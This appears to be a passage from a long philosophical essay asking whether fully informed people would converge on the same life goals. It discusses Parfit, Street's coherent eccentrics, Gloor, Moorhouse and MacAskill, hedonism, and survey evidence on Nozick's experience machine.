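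Parfit's appeal to distorting influences is also risky. Nietzsche was ill for much of his life, which may well have affected his view of pain, but a comfortable life could distort someone's view of pain too. Unless we can recognise a distortion without first knowing which view is correct, we could explain away every disagreement, and the prediction of convergence could never fail. Smith's appeal to arrogance and groupthink has the same problem.

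### Near-unanimity about one precise theory

Parfit does not say exactly how similar people's beliefs would have to be. Lukas Gloor sets a much stricter standard for what he calls One Compelling Axiology (an axiology is a theory of what is valuable). He would accept that such an axiology exists if all philosophically inclined people, after reflecting under ideal conditions, thought the question of what is valuable was precise enough to answer and gave nearly the same highly specific answer. Ideal conditions include any help they could coherently ask for, such as a well-intentioned superintelligent AI to answer their questions.

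The theory would have to specify what makes a life go well, what it means to do good for others impartially, which beings count and how much, whether creating new happy beings is good in itself, and how to compare outcomes in an infinite universe. Gloor asks for this much detail because people can easily agree on vague principles. Shinger and Shcanlon, for example, both want to treat everyone as equals but disagree about what that involves. Gloor thinks that if people did agree on all these details regardless of their starting views, he would have little reason to trust his present opinions over those of someone whose views strike him as absurd.

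Nobody can run this test today, but Gloor doubts that people would pass it. Several theories of well-being and several notions of impartiality are each consistent and very attractive to some careful thinkers, but they contradict one another. Some philosophers hope that pleasure will be the exception. *Moral realism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the strongest form of this convergence "almost certainly false", though it accepts that people would agree to some degree.

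The test requires people to agree precisely about what is good for others, but they can do so without making the good of others their life goal. If everyone passed the test, Tom would know exactly how much better the world would be if he went to the clinic, but he might still care more about being at home when his children come back from school.

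## Why might fully informed people still differ in their final goals?

Smith's 1994 argument required every possible reasoner to end up with the same desires, so one coherent exception would refute it. Philosophers have imagined several people who have a bizarre or cruel final goal but make no mistake of fact or logic. Sharon Street calls them ideally coherent eccentrics. Other arguments for lasting difference don't depend on such unusual people. Gloor thinks the ideas around which people build their life goals are too vague to lead everyone to the same goals. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even people who accept the same moral theory could disagree about what to aim for.

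### Three imaginary people

Parfit (1984) described a man who cares about pleasure and pain in every part of his future except Tuesdays. He minds pain as much as anyone when a Tuesday comes, but beforehand he would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one it will hurt, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar.

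Allan Gibbard added two darker cases. His coherent Caligula wants to torture people for fun, and would still want to after thinking it over with all the facts. His coherent anorexic would rather starve to death than be heavy enough to live. She knows that she will die, sees her body accurately, and wants to be thin more than she wants anything else, such as more time with her friends.

Street (2009) argued that people like this are possible, and that they seem mad only until we imagine their psychology in detail. We tend to picture an ordinary man and add one strange preference, which would conflict with much else he wants. Street thinks an accurately imagined eccentric would seem less like a human being than like "an interesting visitor from another planet". Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, imagines a Caligula who knows how much torture hurts, expects other people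 to condemn and punish him, and can think of many other ways to have fun, but still prefers torture. The real Caligula had a reputation for killing on a whim, and nothing suggests that he was this reflective, so he was probably mistaken even by his own standards.

Street considers two ways to fill in the Tuesday case. The man's preferences might change at midnight, which fits Parfit's description, so that he books the operation on Monday and does everything he can to cancel it on Tuesday. He then seems more like two people fighting over the same body than one person with an odd preference. Alternatively, he might still be indifferent to the pain when Tuesday comes. Street calls this man Indy and supposes that he goes through a regular cycle in which pain stops bothering him for a day, much as a Buddhist monk might detach himself from the pain of hot coals. Since Indy feels the surgeon's knife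 but is calm about it, booking his operations for Tuesdays looks quite sensible.

Richard Chappell objects, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), that Indy's choice is sensible only because he no longer has the preference in question. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that pain had stopped bothering him and work out that it must be Tuesday. He prefers to have pain when it won't make him suffer, as anyone would. To test whether it is irrational to be indifferent to pain just because it falls on a Tuesday, we have to imagine that pain bothers him as much on Tuesdays as on any other day.

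Chappell therefore offers Indy a choice. A machine will either give him intense suffering on Tuesday, after convincing him that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself, or give him moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as the man Parfit described.

This is a good objection to the claim that the Tuesday case becomes reasonable once we know more about the man's psychology. But Chappell has not ruled out someone who knows all the facts, reasons consistently and still chooses the worse suffering. Street could accept that such a person would suffer terribly, and say that he is very unlike us but not mistaken. Chappell's case against him then rests on how irrational the choice seems. The objection also doesn't help with Caligula, whose goal is just as horrible once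 we know more about his psychology.

### Are the eccentrics making a mistake?

Moral realists, and others who think some things are worth wanting regardless of what anyone wants, can say that the eccentrics are mistaken even if they never find out. Parfit thinks Hume's followers wrongly assume that reasoning is only about beliefs. He thinks there are also reasons for acting, and that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting. The Tuesday man says he prefers the agony because it will be on a Tuesday, and Parfit answers that this "is no reason."

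He accepts that many kinds of things can be worth wanting. He sees nothing irrational in loving cold showers, or in Thomas Nagel's whim that there should be parsley on the moon. Someone might even reasonably choose the worse of two pains as a penance, or to become tougher. The Tuesday man knows he has no such explanation for his preference.

Street's position, which she calls Humean constructivism, leaves less room for mistakes. As Hopster explains it, people are right about their reasons if their judgment would survive scrutiny in light of the facts and everything else they value. Laura, who orders bluefin tuna without knowing it is endangered, is wrong if she already cares about endangered species. She may also be wrong if she values being imaginative about her choices and has never thought to question what her parents always ordered. But if Caligula's judgment that he has a reason to torture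 people would survive this scrutiny, he is right. Other people may have excellent reasons to stop him, and Street thinks we should separate whether he is immoral from what he has reason to do.

A former member of the Ku Klux Klan presents a harder problem for Street's view. He now despises his old racism and thinks he was wrong at the time, not only that he has changed since. Street can agree that he was wrong if something he already valued would have led him to leave the Klan had he thought properly. Hopster adds that if nothing he valued then could have led him to leave, it would be odd for him to criticise his earlier self. This reply is hard to accept because people ashamed of past cruelty don't first check whether they could have reasoned their way out of it. The harm to their victims also seems to explain what was wrong better than any inconsistency in their own outlook.

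Hopster thinks ordinary opinion may favor Street's view more than philosophers assume. In a 2011 study by Sarkissian and colleagues, people were inclined to say that someone must be wrong when two members of their own culture disagreed about morality. They were less inclined to say so when one of the two came from a very different culture, and even less when one was an alien. If the coherent Caligula is more like an alien than a Roman, people might not think him mistaken. Nobody had tested this when Hopster wrote, and a survey could show only what people believe about such cases.

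Even if the realists are right that Caligula is mistaken, he would not necessarily come to agree with everyone else. If he is an ideally coherent eccentric, he would not see his mistake even after reflecting under ideal conditions, so the disagreement would last.

In 1984, Parfit thought it was hard to predict whether people who know the facts and think clearly would still have irrational desires, unless we settle the matter by definition. Hopster suggests that we might not count beings like Caligula as moral agents. That wouldn't help a defender of convergence, because it would secure agreement among moral agents only by excluding those who disagree.

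### From possible people to actual ones

The mere possibility of such people counts against Smith's original thesis but not against Parfit's Convergence Claim, which is only about humans. Hopster expects human values to overlap a good deal after reflection, because humans share an evolutionary history, many needs and a growing stock of knowledge. Unlike Gibbard's character, real people with anorexia often misjudge their own bodies, and many badly want things that the illness takes from them. Imagining someone without these conflicts can't show us what real people with anorexia would want if they were well informed and healthy.

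Parfit imagines a man who cares equally about everything that will happen to him in the next year and half as much about anything later. This man would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks of pain in eleven months, because to him the three weeks count as only one and a half. Parfit thinks it is irrational to draw such an arbitrary line. But many real people care less about pain the further in the future it is, with no sudden drop after a year, and Parfit is more hesitant to call them irrational. Well-informed people might well continue to differ in how much they care about the distant future.

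Another of Parfit's characters gives generously when a flood hits people less than a mile from his home, and gives nothing when the victims live a mile and a quarter away. Parfit calls this irrational too. But although he believed that some desires are irrational however well informed the person is, he says it is not irrational to care equally about everyone, or to care more about members of one's own community. Mara and Tom differ in roughly this way. Anyone who thinks they would come to agree needs some further reason why one of them would change.

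### Two ideas that are under-defined

Many people who think carefully about what to live for end up with one of two broad aims: living a life that is good for them, or doing good impartially. Gloor argues that both aims are under-defined, with several equally defensible versions. Some versions can be ruled out, since nobody could defend sorting pebbles as a form of altruism. But he thinks several will still remain, and people will have to choose among them.

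In an ordinary lifespan and career, we rarely notice that "good for me" is under-defined. Gloor asks whether people should try to survive for a billion years, even if that makes their lives less comfortable now, or enjoy life as it comes and not worry much about dying this century. Someone who took the first aim seriously would have to keep reminding herself that her happiness over the next few decades hardly matters compared with her chance of surviving. Some people would enjoy living like this, especially those who already like planning and preparing for disasters. Others would feel that they were no longer really living. Both groups could know the same facts about medicine and their own temperaments.

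Doing good impartially is under-defined partly because it depends on what is good for each person, which is itself under-defined. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed understanding the moral point of view as counting everyone's good equally, where each person's good depends on that person. Gloor considers this the best argument for a single correct account of altruism, but replies that if there are several defensible views of what is good for one person, there are also several views of what is good for everyone.

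Giving people whatever they want would not easily avoid this, because people often have conflicting wants and somebody has to decide which of them count. Many also want things that do not benefit them. Gloor contrasts a man who dreams of being emperor of his own planet with an activist who wants to reduce animal suffering, even at the expense of her own happiness. Helping the activist get what she wants may not make her life better at all. Gloor therefore thinks satisfying preferences may be more a way for people with different goals to cooperate than a form of altruism, though he accepts that someone could reasonably see it as altruism.

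Fully informed people may still differ in their final goals, most clearly when their choices affect who will exist. Suppose Mara's clinic can fund either a programme that would save ten children or fertility treatment that would lead to the birth of fifteen children with happy lives. Mara and a colleague agree on these figures, and both want to consider everyone's interests equally. The colleague counts a happy new life as a benefit, while Mara thinks that children who are never born have no interests to consider. Equal consideration is a rule about how to treat people who exist or will exist. Neither that rule nor more information about the treatments would settle their disagreement.

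A realist could reply that vague ideas sometimes turn out to have a best precise version. Biologists had good reason to stop calling whales fish once they learned how whales are related to other animals. Perhaps someone will learn enough about well-being to show that either Mara or her colleague has drawn the line in the wrong place. Gloor rejects the forms of realism that would make this likely, and his argument depends on that. Without that step, he has shown only that our present ideas don't settle such questions, not that nothing could settle them.

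### Choosing a life goal as one chooses a career

Gloor also has a psychological reason to expect lasting differences. He thinks people choose life goals in what he calls "planning mode", the same way they decide what to do at the weekend. When he decides between skiing and staying at home, he pictures both weekends and considers the fun on the slopes, the cold, the queues and the worry that he is not active enough. He knows which weekend would be more comfortable, but he still has to decide how much comfort matters to him. As he leans towards skiing, he starts to see the cold as a chance to build resilience and staying at home as lazy. He considers the decision right when he no longer fears that he is giving in to social pressure or a weakness of character.

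Gloor thinks that choosing a life goal is a more serious version of choosing a career. Nobody thinks that one career is correct for everyone. A novelist, a social worker and a Navy SEAL differ in temperament and in what they find meaningful. When choosing a life goal, people imagine their future with different goals, or with none, and commit to the option they feel most satisfied with as they decide, even if they don't expect it to make them happiest. Someone may choose a demanding form of altruism for the purpose and responsibility it would give her, knowing that her life would be easier without it.

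This seems a plausible description of how people commit themselves, but it is weak evidence about what fully informed people would choose. Gloor says he considers only the options that happen to occur to him, and full information would correct that. People with the same final goal can also have good reason to choose different careers. If two people both want to relieve suffering but one faints at the sight of blood, that person has good reason not to become a surgeon, even if the other does.

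The same reply applies to another of Gloor's arguments. He says that if everyone had the same life goals, individual psychology and experience couldn't matter to how people should live. But psychology and experience could still matter a great deal to how each person should pursue a shared goal, much as Smith's beer drinker and wine drinker can agree about what to want in each other's circumstances.

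Gloor's comparison is more convincing when we ask what would make people's choices converge. Information can tell a woman what life would be like with or without children. If she could happily commit to either life, and would then come to see the other's attractions as unimportant, it is hard to say what further fact would move her towards someone else's choice. Unless we claim, as a realist can, that one of the two lives is better, we have no particular reason to expect everyone to choose the same one.

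### Two utilitarians who want different worlds

Lasting disagreement may also have sources other than vague ideas. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider two people, whom we can call Ruth and Omar, who started with different values but both became classical utilitarians after long reflection. Classical utilitarians want the world to contain as much happiness as possible, after subtracting suffering. In today's world, Ruth and Omar would agree about most practical questions, and both would pay for mosquito nets.

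Now suppose Ruth and Omar control the resources of a whole galaxy, computers can have experiences, and the two have to decide which experiences to create. The range must be vast, including kinds nobody has ever had and kinds nobody could have while remaining the same person. Suppose a certain amount of energy can keep ten minds in calm contentment or one mind in an ecstasy unlike anything a human has felt. Ruth thinks an hour of the ecstasy contains fifty times as much happiness as an hour of contentment, while Omar thinks it contains only twice as much.

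| | Ten contented minds | One ecstatic mind |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's total | 10 | 50 |
| Omar's total | 10 | 2 |

Ruth would fill the galaxy with ecstasy and Omar would fill it with contentment. By her figures, his galaxy would contain a fifth of the happiness it could have had, and he would think the same of hers. (The figures are invented, but any two people who rate unfamiliar experiences differently enough will face the same problem.)

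Moorhouse and MacAskill call the choices that a theory leaves open "free parameters". Ruth and Omar must also agree about which physical structures produce happiness most efficiently. People who are not both utilitarians have more to settle, such as what makes a life go well, whether anything matters besides how well lives go, and how to weigh one good against another. If each extra amount of a good matters less than the last, they must agree on exactly how quickly its value declines. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why people with different starting intuitions would answer all these questions the same way if there is no moral truth to guide them. They think that expecting shared human preferences to produce agreement would be like expecting two people to pick "the same needle out of an astronomical haystack".

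A hedonist could object that Ruth and Omar disagree about a fact. If every experience contains a definite amount of happiness, at least one of them has the amounts wrong, and full information would correct the error. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that if moral realism is false, experiences have no shared and obvious qualities that indicate how valuable they are. But someone can reject moral realism and still think that the intensity of a pleasure is a psychological fact, like the loudness of a sound to a listener. The disagreement will last only if Ruth and Omar are judging the value of ecstasy and contentment, and not only estimating how strong each feeling is. That is plausible for experiences as different as these, but less so for a mild headache and a severe one.

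Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that agreement today may not last, because people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards the same place. Common needs might draw people together to some extent, and a moral truth they could recognise might do so much more strongly.

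Whether people converge also depends on how closely their goals have to match. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether humanity will reach a future nearly as good as possible, and they think small differences in values could lose most of the future's potential value. Most people choose what to live for on a much smaller scale. Ruth and Omar could work side by side at Mara's clinic for forty years and never find out that they disagreed. They share a goal if we describe it broadly, as Sobel warned that defenders of convergence might do, and differ only when it is specific enough to determine which experiences to create. If they had a galaxy to fill, they might agree to divide it, but they would still have different goals.

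### Learning the moral truth without being moved by it

If moral realism is true, there is a true moral view for people to converge on, and Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this makes convergence more likely. But they expect most people to find that view very weird, even alien. People might believe it and still not want to do what it requires.

Whether learning the moral truth would change people's goals depends on how moral belief is related to motivation. According to externalists, someone can sincerely believe that stealing is wrong and be no less willing to steal. If they are right, everyone could learn the moral truth and many people might not care. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this may already happen when people believe they ought to give money to charity but don't. According to internalists, anyone who really believes that stealing is wrong is at least somewhat reluctant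 to steal. If internalists are right, though, people who like their lives as they are have a reason to avoid finding out what morality requires, just as some people would rather not hear a lecture about charity.

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask us to imagine buying a birthday present for a partner while suspecting that, after very long ethical reflection, we would no longer think a partner's interests matter more than a stranger's. They doubt that many people would spend the money according to that more reflective self's conclusions.

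The internalist version shows why people might never become fully informed. It doesn't show that fully informed people would have different goals, because people who refuse to learn something are not fully informed. The externalist version does bear on the question, because it describes people who have learned everything and still want different things. Smith would call these people incoherent, but an externalist can deny that they have reasoned badly, since they have drawn the correct conclusion about morality and care more about other things.

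How often this would happen depends on what the moral truth is. If it is mainly that agony is bad, as in Parfit's favourite example, most people already care about agony to some extent. If it requires people to give their own children no more weight than anyone else's, a parent could follow the argument, find no mistake in it, and still put their own children first.

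## Is pleasure what everyone really wants, even those who deny it?

Hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and displeasure the only thing bad in itself. Hedonists can say that a parent who follows the moral argument and still puts her own children first wants the happiness they give her for its own sake. They can add that everyone shares this goal of happiness, including people who sincerely deny it. If everyone did have this goal, well-informed people would converge on pleasure, and many people today would be wrong about what they care about most.

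"Everyone really wants pleasure" can mean several things. Psychological hedonists claim that people's motive is always to get more pleasure and less displeasure for themselves. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette and Neil Sinhababu make a claim about value, that anyone who attends to an experience of pleasure can tell that it is good. Other hedonists predict that careful reasoners would come to recognise pleasure as what they had been living for, which Gloor calls the "True Life Goal". One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, people might pursue pleasure all their lives and be foolish to do so, or many might be indifferent to pleasure even if it is the only good thing.

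### Do people always aim at pleasure?

Many of Arpaly's students are drawn to psychological hedonism, and she responds with examples of people who knowingly accept less pleasure. Phirose has read that people raising children have more moments of misery than similar people without children. This matches his own experience, yet he would have children again. Marcia watched the Boston Red Sox lose for decades, and when they finally won the World Series, she declared that it had all been worth it.

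The students reply that a short period of great joy must have outweighed the years of gloom. Arpaly finds this implausible, because a brain can produce only so much pleasure at a time, and a few good months can't make up for many bad years. She also thinks the students have the explanation backwards. A win delights Marcia because she already wants the team to win, and it gives no pleasure to people who don't care about baseball. People often get what they want without enjoying it. Arpaly wants running water, but she has always had it and gets little pleasure from it.

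A subtler version of the claim is about where desires come from. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure determines how all our desires form. Phirose might then want children only because pleasure had trained him to want them, even if he never thinks about pleasure. But, as Nadia's piano playing showed, where a desire comes from does not settle what it is a desire for. Gloor points out that natural selection also shaped people to leave descendants, and hardly anyone concludes that leaving descendants is everybody's secret goal. Hedonists can still say that Phirose unconsciously wants pleasure, but they need evidence for this besides their theory.

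### An argument from moral disagreement

Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, does not need the claim that people always pursue pleasure. He argues that the goodness of pleasure, with whatever follows from it, is all that anyone can know about what is good. He begins with an argument that would leave us with no moral beliefs at all:

1. Whenever people disagree about morality, at least one of them is wrong.
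2. People disagree about morality a great deal.
3. If there is a great deal of error about a subject, we should keep only the beliefs about it that come from a reliable method.
4. If there is a great deal of error about morality, no method of forming moral beliefs is reliable.
5. There is a great deal of error about morality (from 1 and 2).
6. So we should keep only the moral beliefs that come from a reliable method (from 3 and 5).
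7. But no method of forming moral beliefs is reliable (from 4 and 5).
8. So we should give up all our moral beliefs (from 6 and 7).

One of Sinhababu's examples of disagreement comes from the end of the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus's son hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. Homer treats this as a small part of a happy ending. Some philosophers say that such disputes are really about facts, but Sinhababu thinks people often choose their facts to suit their morals. For example, people who already think men should rule over women readily believe that women are less intelligent. He supports the third step by comparing morality with the stock market, where investors disagree so much about which shares will do best that a sensible person without inside information has no opinion.

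Sinhababu avoids the conclusion by rejecting the fourth step. He thinks we have one reliable method, phenomenal introspection, which means looking inward at an experience to see what it is like. Someone looking at a lemon can tell that her experience of yellow is bright, and someone enjoying a meal can tell that her experience is good. Another person's pleasure must be good too if it feels the same, so the argument favours caring about everyone's pleasure. He attributes the belief that sexual pleasure is bad to guilt or disgust, which are unreliable. On his view, fairness and knowledge might also be good in themselves, but we would have no reliable way to find out.

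The first step is easy to resist for life goals. Sinhababu assumes that moral truths hold whatever anyone's attitudes are, and he sets aside philosophers who deny this. Gloor objects that people who don't already believe in such truths have no reason to look for a theory that is right for everyone. Without Sinhababu's assumption, Mara and Tom can want different lives without either being wrong, so their disagreement is not evidence of error.

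Sinhababu's exception is also doubtful. *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, a later short statement of the argument, defends introspection as reliable because it gives us true beliefs about other things, such as how loud a sound seems. But when some philosophers argue that intuition works in mathematics and so might work in ethics, Sinhababu replies that a method can be reliable on one subject and hopeless on another. A critic can say the same about introspection, which might be reliable about loudness and unreliable about value.

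Even if the argument succeeded, it would not show that pleasure is everyone's True Life Goal. Sinhababu expects hedonism to still feel wrong even to hedonists, much as an optical illusion looks the same to people who know it is an illusion. People who accept hedonism while it still feels wrong to them have been persuaded by an argument without recognising pleasure as what they were living for.

### From "feels good" to "worth pursuing"

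Gloor accepts that pleasure is good in the sense that, other things being equal, nobody has grounds to object to it and people often come to want it. Hedonists need the much stronger claim that everyone should try to get as much pleasure as possible. This implies that more pleasure is always better, that ignoring any pleasure is a mistake, and that no state of mind without pleasure is desirable in itself. Gloor doesn't see how introspection could establish all that, because people can learn from it only what pleasure feels like, while the stronger claim is about how to treat pleasure in every part of life.

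His own case illustrates the difference. He would prefer a short, easy life to millions of happy years that he could have only after a great deal of hard work. But he does work hard for other people and for relationships that mean something to him. He suspects that hedonists feel pleasure the same way he does but treat their own strong response to it as part of the pleasure itself, and so expect everyone who looks inward to find that response there.

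There is some evidence that people differ in whether pleasure is their main goal. Dolan (2025), in *Happiness maximization appears to be a culturally specific preference*, reports a study that found the drive to put positive emotions above all else largely in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. A hedonist could answer that people in other cultures have been taught to overlook their real goal. But someone from one of those cultures could reply, just as reasonably, that the hedonist has been taught to mistake a Western ideal for a universal one.

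In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, Carlsmith argues that knowing pleasure very directly would not help a moral realist. A nihilist, who thinks that nothing really matters, can agree that pleasure feels good and that nobody is wrong about how it feels, but still deny that anyone has a reason to promote it. Carlsmith also argues that if goodness is something over and above all the descriptive facts about the world, as some realists think, we could have exactly the same experiences even if goodness belonged to eating bricks instead of pleasure. A hot bath would feel just as nice, and we would be just as sure that it was good.

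Other realists say that goodness is pleasure. As Carlsmith reconstructs Hewitt Rawlette's view, people get their concept of goodness from the way pleasure feels, so "good" just means that feeling. If she is right, introspection does reveal goodness, but only because of her definition, and feeling pleasure can't show whether that definition is correct. Sinhababu instead thinks that hope and delight represent things as good, and that they do so accurately when those things share their pleasant character. He only sketches this theory and leaves its defence for another time. It may be correct, but someone could introspect carefully for years without arriving at it.

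Hedonism still deserves to be taken seriously. It is hard to see why a world of rocks and tables with no conscious beings would matter, and a world with as many beings as possible in agony seems as bad as any world could be. But consciousness may be necessary for anything to matter without being the only thing that matters. And people who agree that agony is bad can disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing that makes a life good.

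### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a test of this disagreement in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. In his 1989 version, people enter for life and forget that they did. Everyone else can use a machine too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. Nozick expected most people to refuse, even though the machine would give them more pleasure than their own lives. Philosophers long treated the thought experiment as a decisive objection to hedonism.

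Hedonists reply that people refuse for other reasons. Some don't believe the machine would work, or can't stop thinking about the family they would leave behind. Others may prefer to keep the life they have, a tendency known as status quo bias. People may even refuse because they want to avoid displeasure. In one survey of the 1974 version, in which users come out every two years to choose new experiences, 9% of those who refused said that coming out would be depressing, or something similar.

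The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested the status quo explanation by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in a machine, then asked whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported in 2010 that 54% wanted to leave when told nothing about their real lives. The figure was 50% among those told they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 13% among those told they would wake up in a maximum security prison.

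These groups were very small. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, notes that the prison figure represents 3 students out of 24. He gave Nozick's original story to 79 of his own students, and 66 chose reality. He then removed what he considered distractions from the story. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, gives the effect of each change. Removing those details raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking what would be best for a stranger named Boris added another 12 points, and supposing that Boris had already spent half his life in a machine added 12 more. In the final version, about 55% of some 80 students chose the machine for Boris.

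This is good evidence that the original refusals were not all due to a love of reality, but much weaker evidence for hedonism. In the final version, Boris had had nearly all his best experiences in the machine and nearly all his worst outside it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that someone who values both pleasure and reality could easily choose the machine for him, just as De Brigard's students could value reality and still not want to wake up in prison. Rowland asked 81 people online about a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of them chose reality.

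Rowland's survey had no option for people who thought the two lives equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a severe flaw. But Rowland also asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Indifferent people should also have split about evenly between the options. A more serious problem is that Boris lost nothing by living in reality in this version, so even someone almost sure that only pleasure matters would have chosen reality, in case it matters too. Most people did explain that reality matters in itself, but Nisbett and Wilson's study of shoppers showed that the reasons people give for a choice are not always why they made it.

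Hindriks and Douven (2018) varied the device instead. They found that 29% of participants accepted a machine, but 53% accepted a pill that would increase their pleasure without replacing the world around them. Perhaps a pill seems less frightening than a machine. The result also fits the idea that many people are happy to have unearned pleasure as long as they don't lose touch with everything else.

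Weijers's online surveys suggest that some people who refuse the experience machine are afraid of losing their real friends and relatives. When he offered people a permanent place in a machine, 42% of 140 said that accepting would be best for them. He told another 101 people that their family and friends had already entered separate machines and would never be in contact with them again, and 68% of this group accepted. In both versions the machine provided improved copies of the people they loved. If they had wanted only the pleasure of company, it should have mattered much less whether the real people were still outside. The result fits the idea that people care about particular friends and relatives, but it isn't conclusive, because life outside would also have become lonelier.

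Gloor has said that he would once have entered the experience machine without hesitation, but that his answer changed within a year, after relationships with particular people became more important to him. He may have acquired a new final goal, in which case he was right about himself both times. That seems at least as likely as the explanation a hedonist might give, that love had clouded his judgment.

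The status quo explanation is also less damaging than it looks, because a preference for what one already has is not always a bias. Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that it can be fully rational, for instance because existing things of value deserve some loyalty. A father might refuse to swap his children for slightly more delightful ones, and few people would want him to change. De Brigard still defends the status quo explanation, together with people's dislike of risk, in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), and adds that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning in them.

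Philosophers are no better than other people at following the conditions of Nozick's experience machine thought experiment. Löhr (2018) found that among those who chose reality over the machine, 46% of philosophers and 39% of other people gave reasons that ignored or added to what they had been told. One philosopher said he could not ignore his husband and son. Nozick asks us to set aside what we owe to others, so this answer doesn't address what is good for the philosopher himself. But it may be the most useful evidence he could have given of what he wants for its own sake.

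That difference limits what these surveys can show about final goals, since most are about what would be best for someone. They also record quick answers, mostly from students and people recruited online, and none gave people time for the long reflection that the True Life Goal claim is about. Still, if everyone's real goal were pleasure and only distractions concealed it, removing the distractions should bring people close to unanimity. In Weijers's survey, just over half favored the machine, even though the story also made it far more enjoyable.

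### When can we tell people that they are wrong about what they want?

Carlsmith imagines a physicist, Phoebe, who is close to a great discovery and loves her family. She dislikes the idea of an experience machine so much that she has hung a signed and witnessed refusal to enter one on her front door. Her neighbour Allan, who has become convinced that only pleasure matters, drugs her and puts her in a machine. There she is happier, but she believes false theories of physics and talks to simulated people. An unconscious robot takes her place at home, and her family never notices.

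Many hedonists would condemn Allan too, because people who act as he does usually cause misery. But if he claims that he gave Phoebe what she really wanted, he needs evidence from cases in which pleasure conflicted with her stated goals. If she had always dropped a line of research as soon as it stopped being fun, and avoided her family whenever they were sad, that would support his claim. If she has spent years on tedious calculations and sat up with sick children, her life fits her own description of what she wants better than it fits Allan's. The proposed merger would have tested Leon in the same way.

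Allan also has to explain how Phoebe came to be mistaken, in a way that someone who doubts hedonism could check. Sinhababu's remark about guilt and sex is a reasonable start in some cases, since we can often find out whether a person feels guilty. It wouldn't be enough to say that Phoebe's feelings must be misleading her because she disagrees with hedonism. Gloor considers it uncharitable to suppose that critics of hedonism can't feel much pleasure or that they confuse means with ends, since many are careful philosophers who know the difference.

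The explanation must also not apply equally well to Allan. Gloor suspects that some people find hedonism attractive because they want a moral theory simple enough for everyone to agree on, and this desire could mislead a person just as guilt could. A hedonist can say that people who camp on frozen lakes would go mad at home, so adventure is how they get their pleasure. The campers can reply that the hedonist calls everything pleasure because he has never loved anything as much as they love the mountains. Gloor notes that such exchanges can go on forever. Either side can describe what the other values as a quirk of psychology, but that doesn't show that anyone is mistaken.

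Allan could drop the claim about what Phoebe wants and say only that she ought to want pleasure, even if she would never agree. He would then no longer need evidence from her behaviour, but he would need an argument that pleasure is the only thing worth wanting, and Carlsmith and Gloor have given good reasons to think introspection cannot supply one. He also could no longer say that he had given her what she wanted. Hedonists are sometimes tempted to combine the two claims, taking the feeling of pleasure as evidence that it is good and then concluding that everyone must secretly want it because it is good.

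The same requirements apply to anyone who thinks that people secretly want something else, such as status, power or the survival of their genes. These requirements can be met. Arpaly's Tonya, for example, could probably come to see that she wanted only the invitations. Gloor describes a case in which it would be just as easy to ask the people involved. Two lovers promised to spend their lives looking for each other, searched for ten years, and gave up. Each now believes the other is dead, and they are standing a few kilometres apart in queues for experience machines, where each will soon have a perfect reunion with a simulated partner. A hedonist who knows this might keep quiet, since the simulated reunions will come sooner and feel better. But if both lovers would leave their queues on learning that the other is alive and nearby, it is hard to believe that they wanted only the feeling of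 being together again.

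## Do people's values come together as they learn, reflect and deliberate?

Philosophers have thought about experience machines more than most people have, and few say they would enter one. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) describes a survey from late 2020 in which 77% said they would not enter and 13% said they would. If everyone's real goal were pleasure, we might expect the people who had thought longest about the question to be more willing.

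Nobody can observe fully informed people, so evidence about whether they would share the same goals has to come from people who have learned or reflected somewhat more than usual, such as philosophers. Researchers have also followed whole countries through decades of schooling and trade, and brought random samples of voters together for a weekend of discussion.

### What philosophers agree about

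Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them at universities in English-speaking countries, to take a survey, and 1,785 completed it. Respondents could accept more than one answer to a question. On ethics, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics (which starts from good character), 32% deontology (which starts from duties) and 31% consequentialism (which starts from outcomes). There was more agreement on moral realism, with 62% for it and 26% against. On what makes a life go well, 53% favoured a list of goods that benefit people whether or not they want them, while 19% chose satisfied desires and 13% chose pleasure or other experiences.

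These are beliefs about theories, and a person's theory need not be their final goal. A consequentialist can live for her children, and two moral realists can disagree about everything morality requires. The experience machine question and a question about immortality come closer to measuring goals, because both are about what philosophers would choose for themselves. The immortality question resembles Gloor's question about trying to live for a billion years, and philosophers are far from agreeing on it. Overall, 43% would choose immortality and 40% would not, but many of these people had volunteered to answer extra questions. Among those who got the question as part of their assigned set, 37% would choose it and 44% would not.

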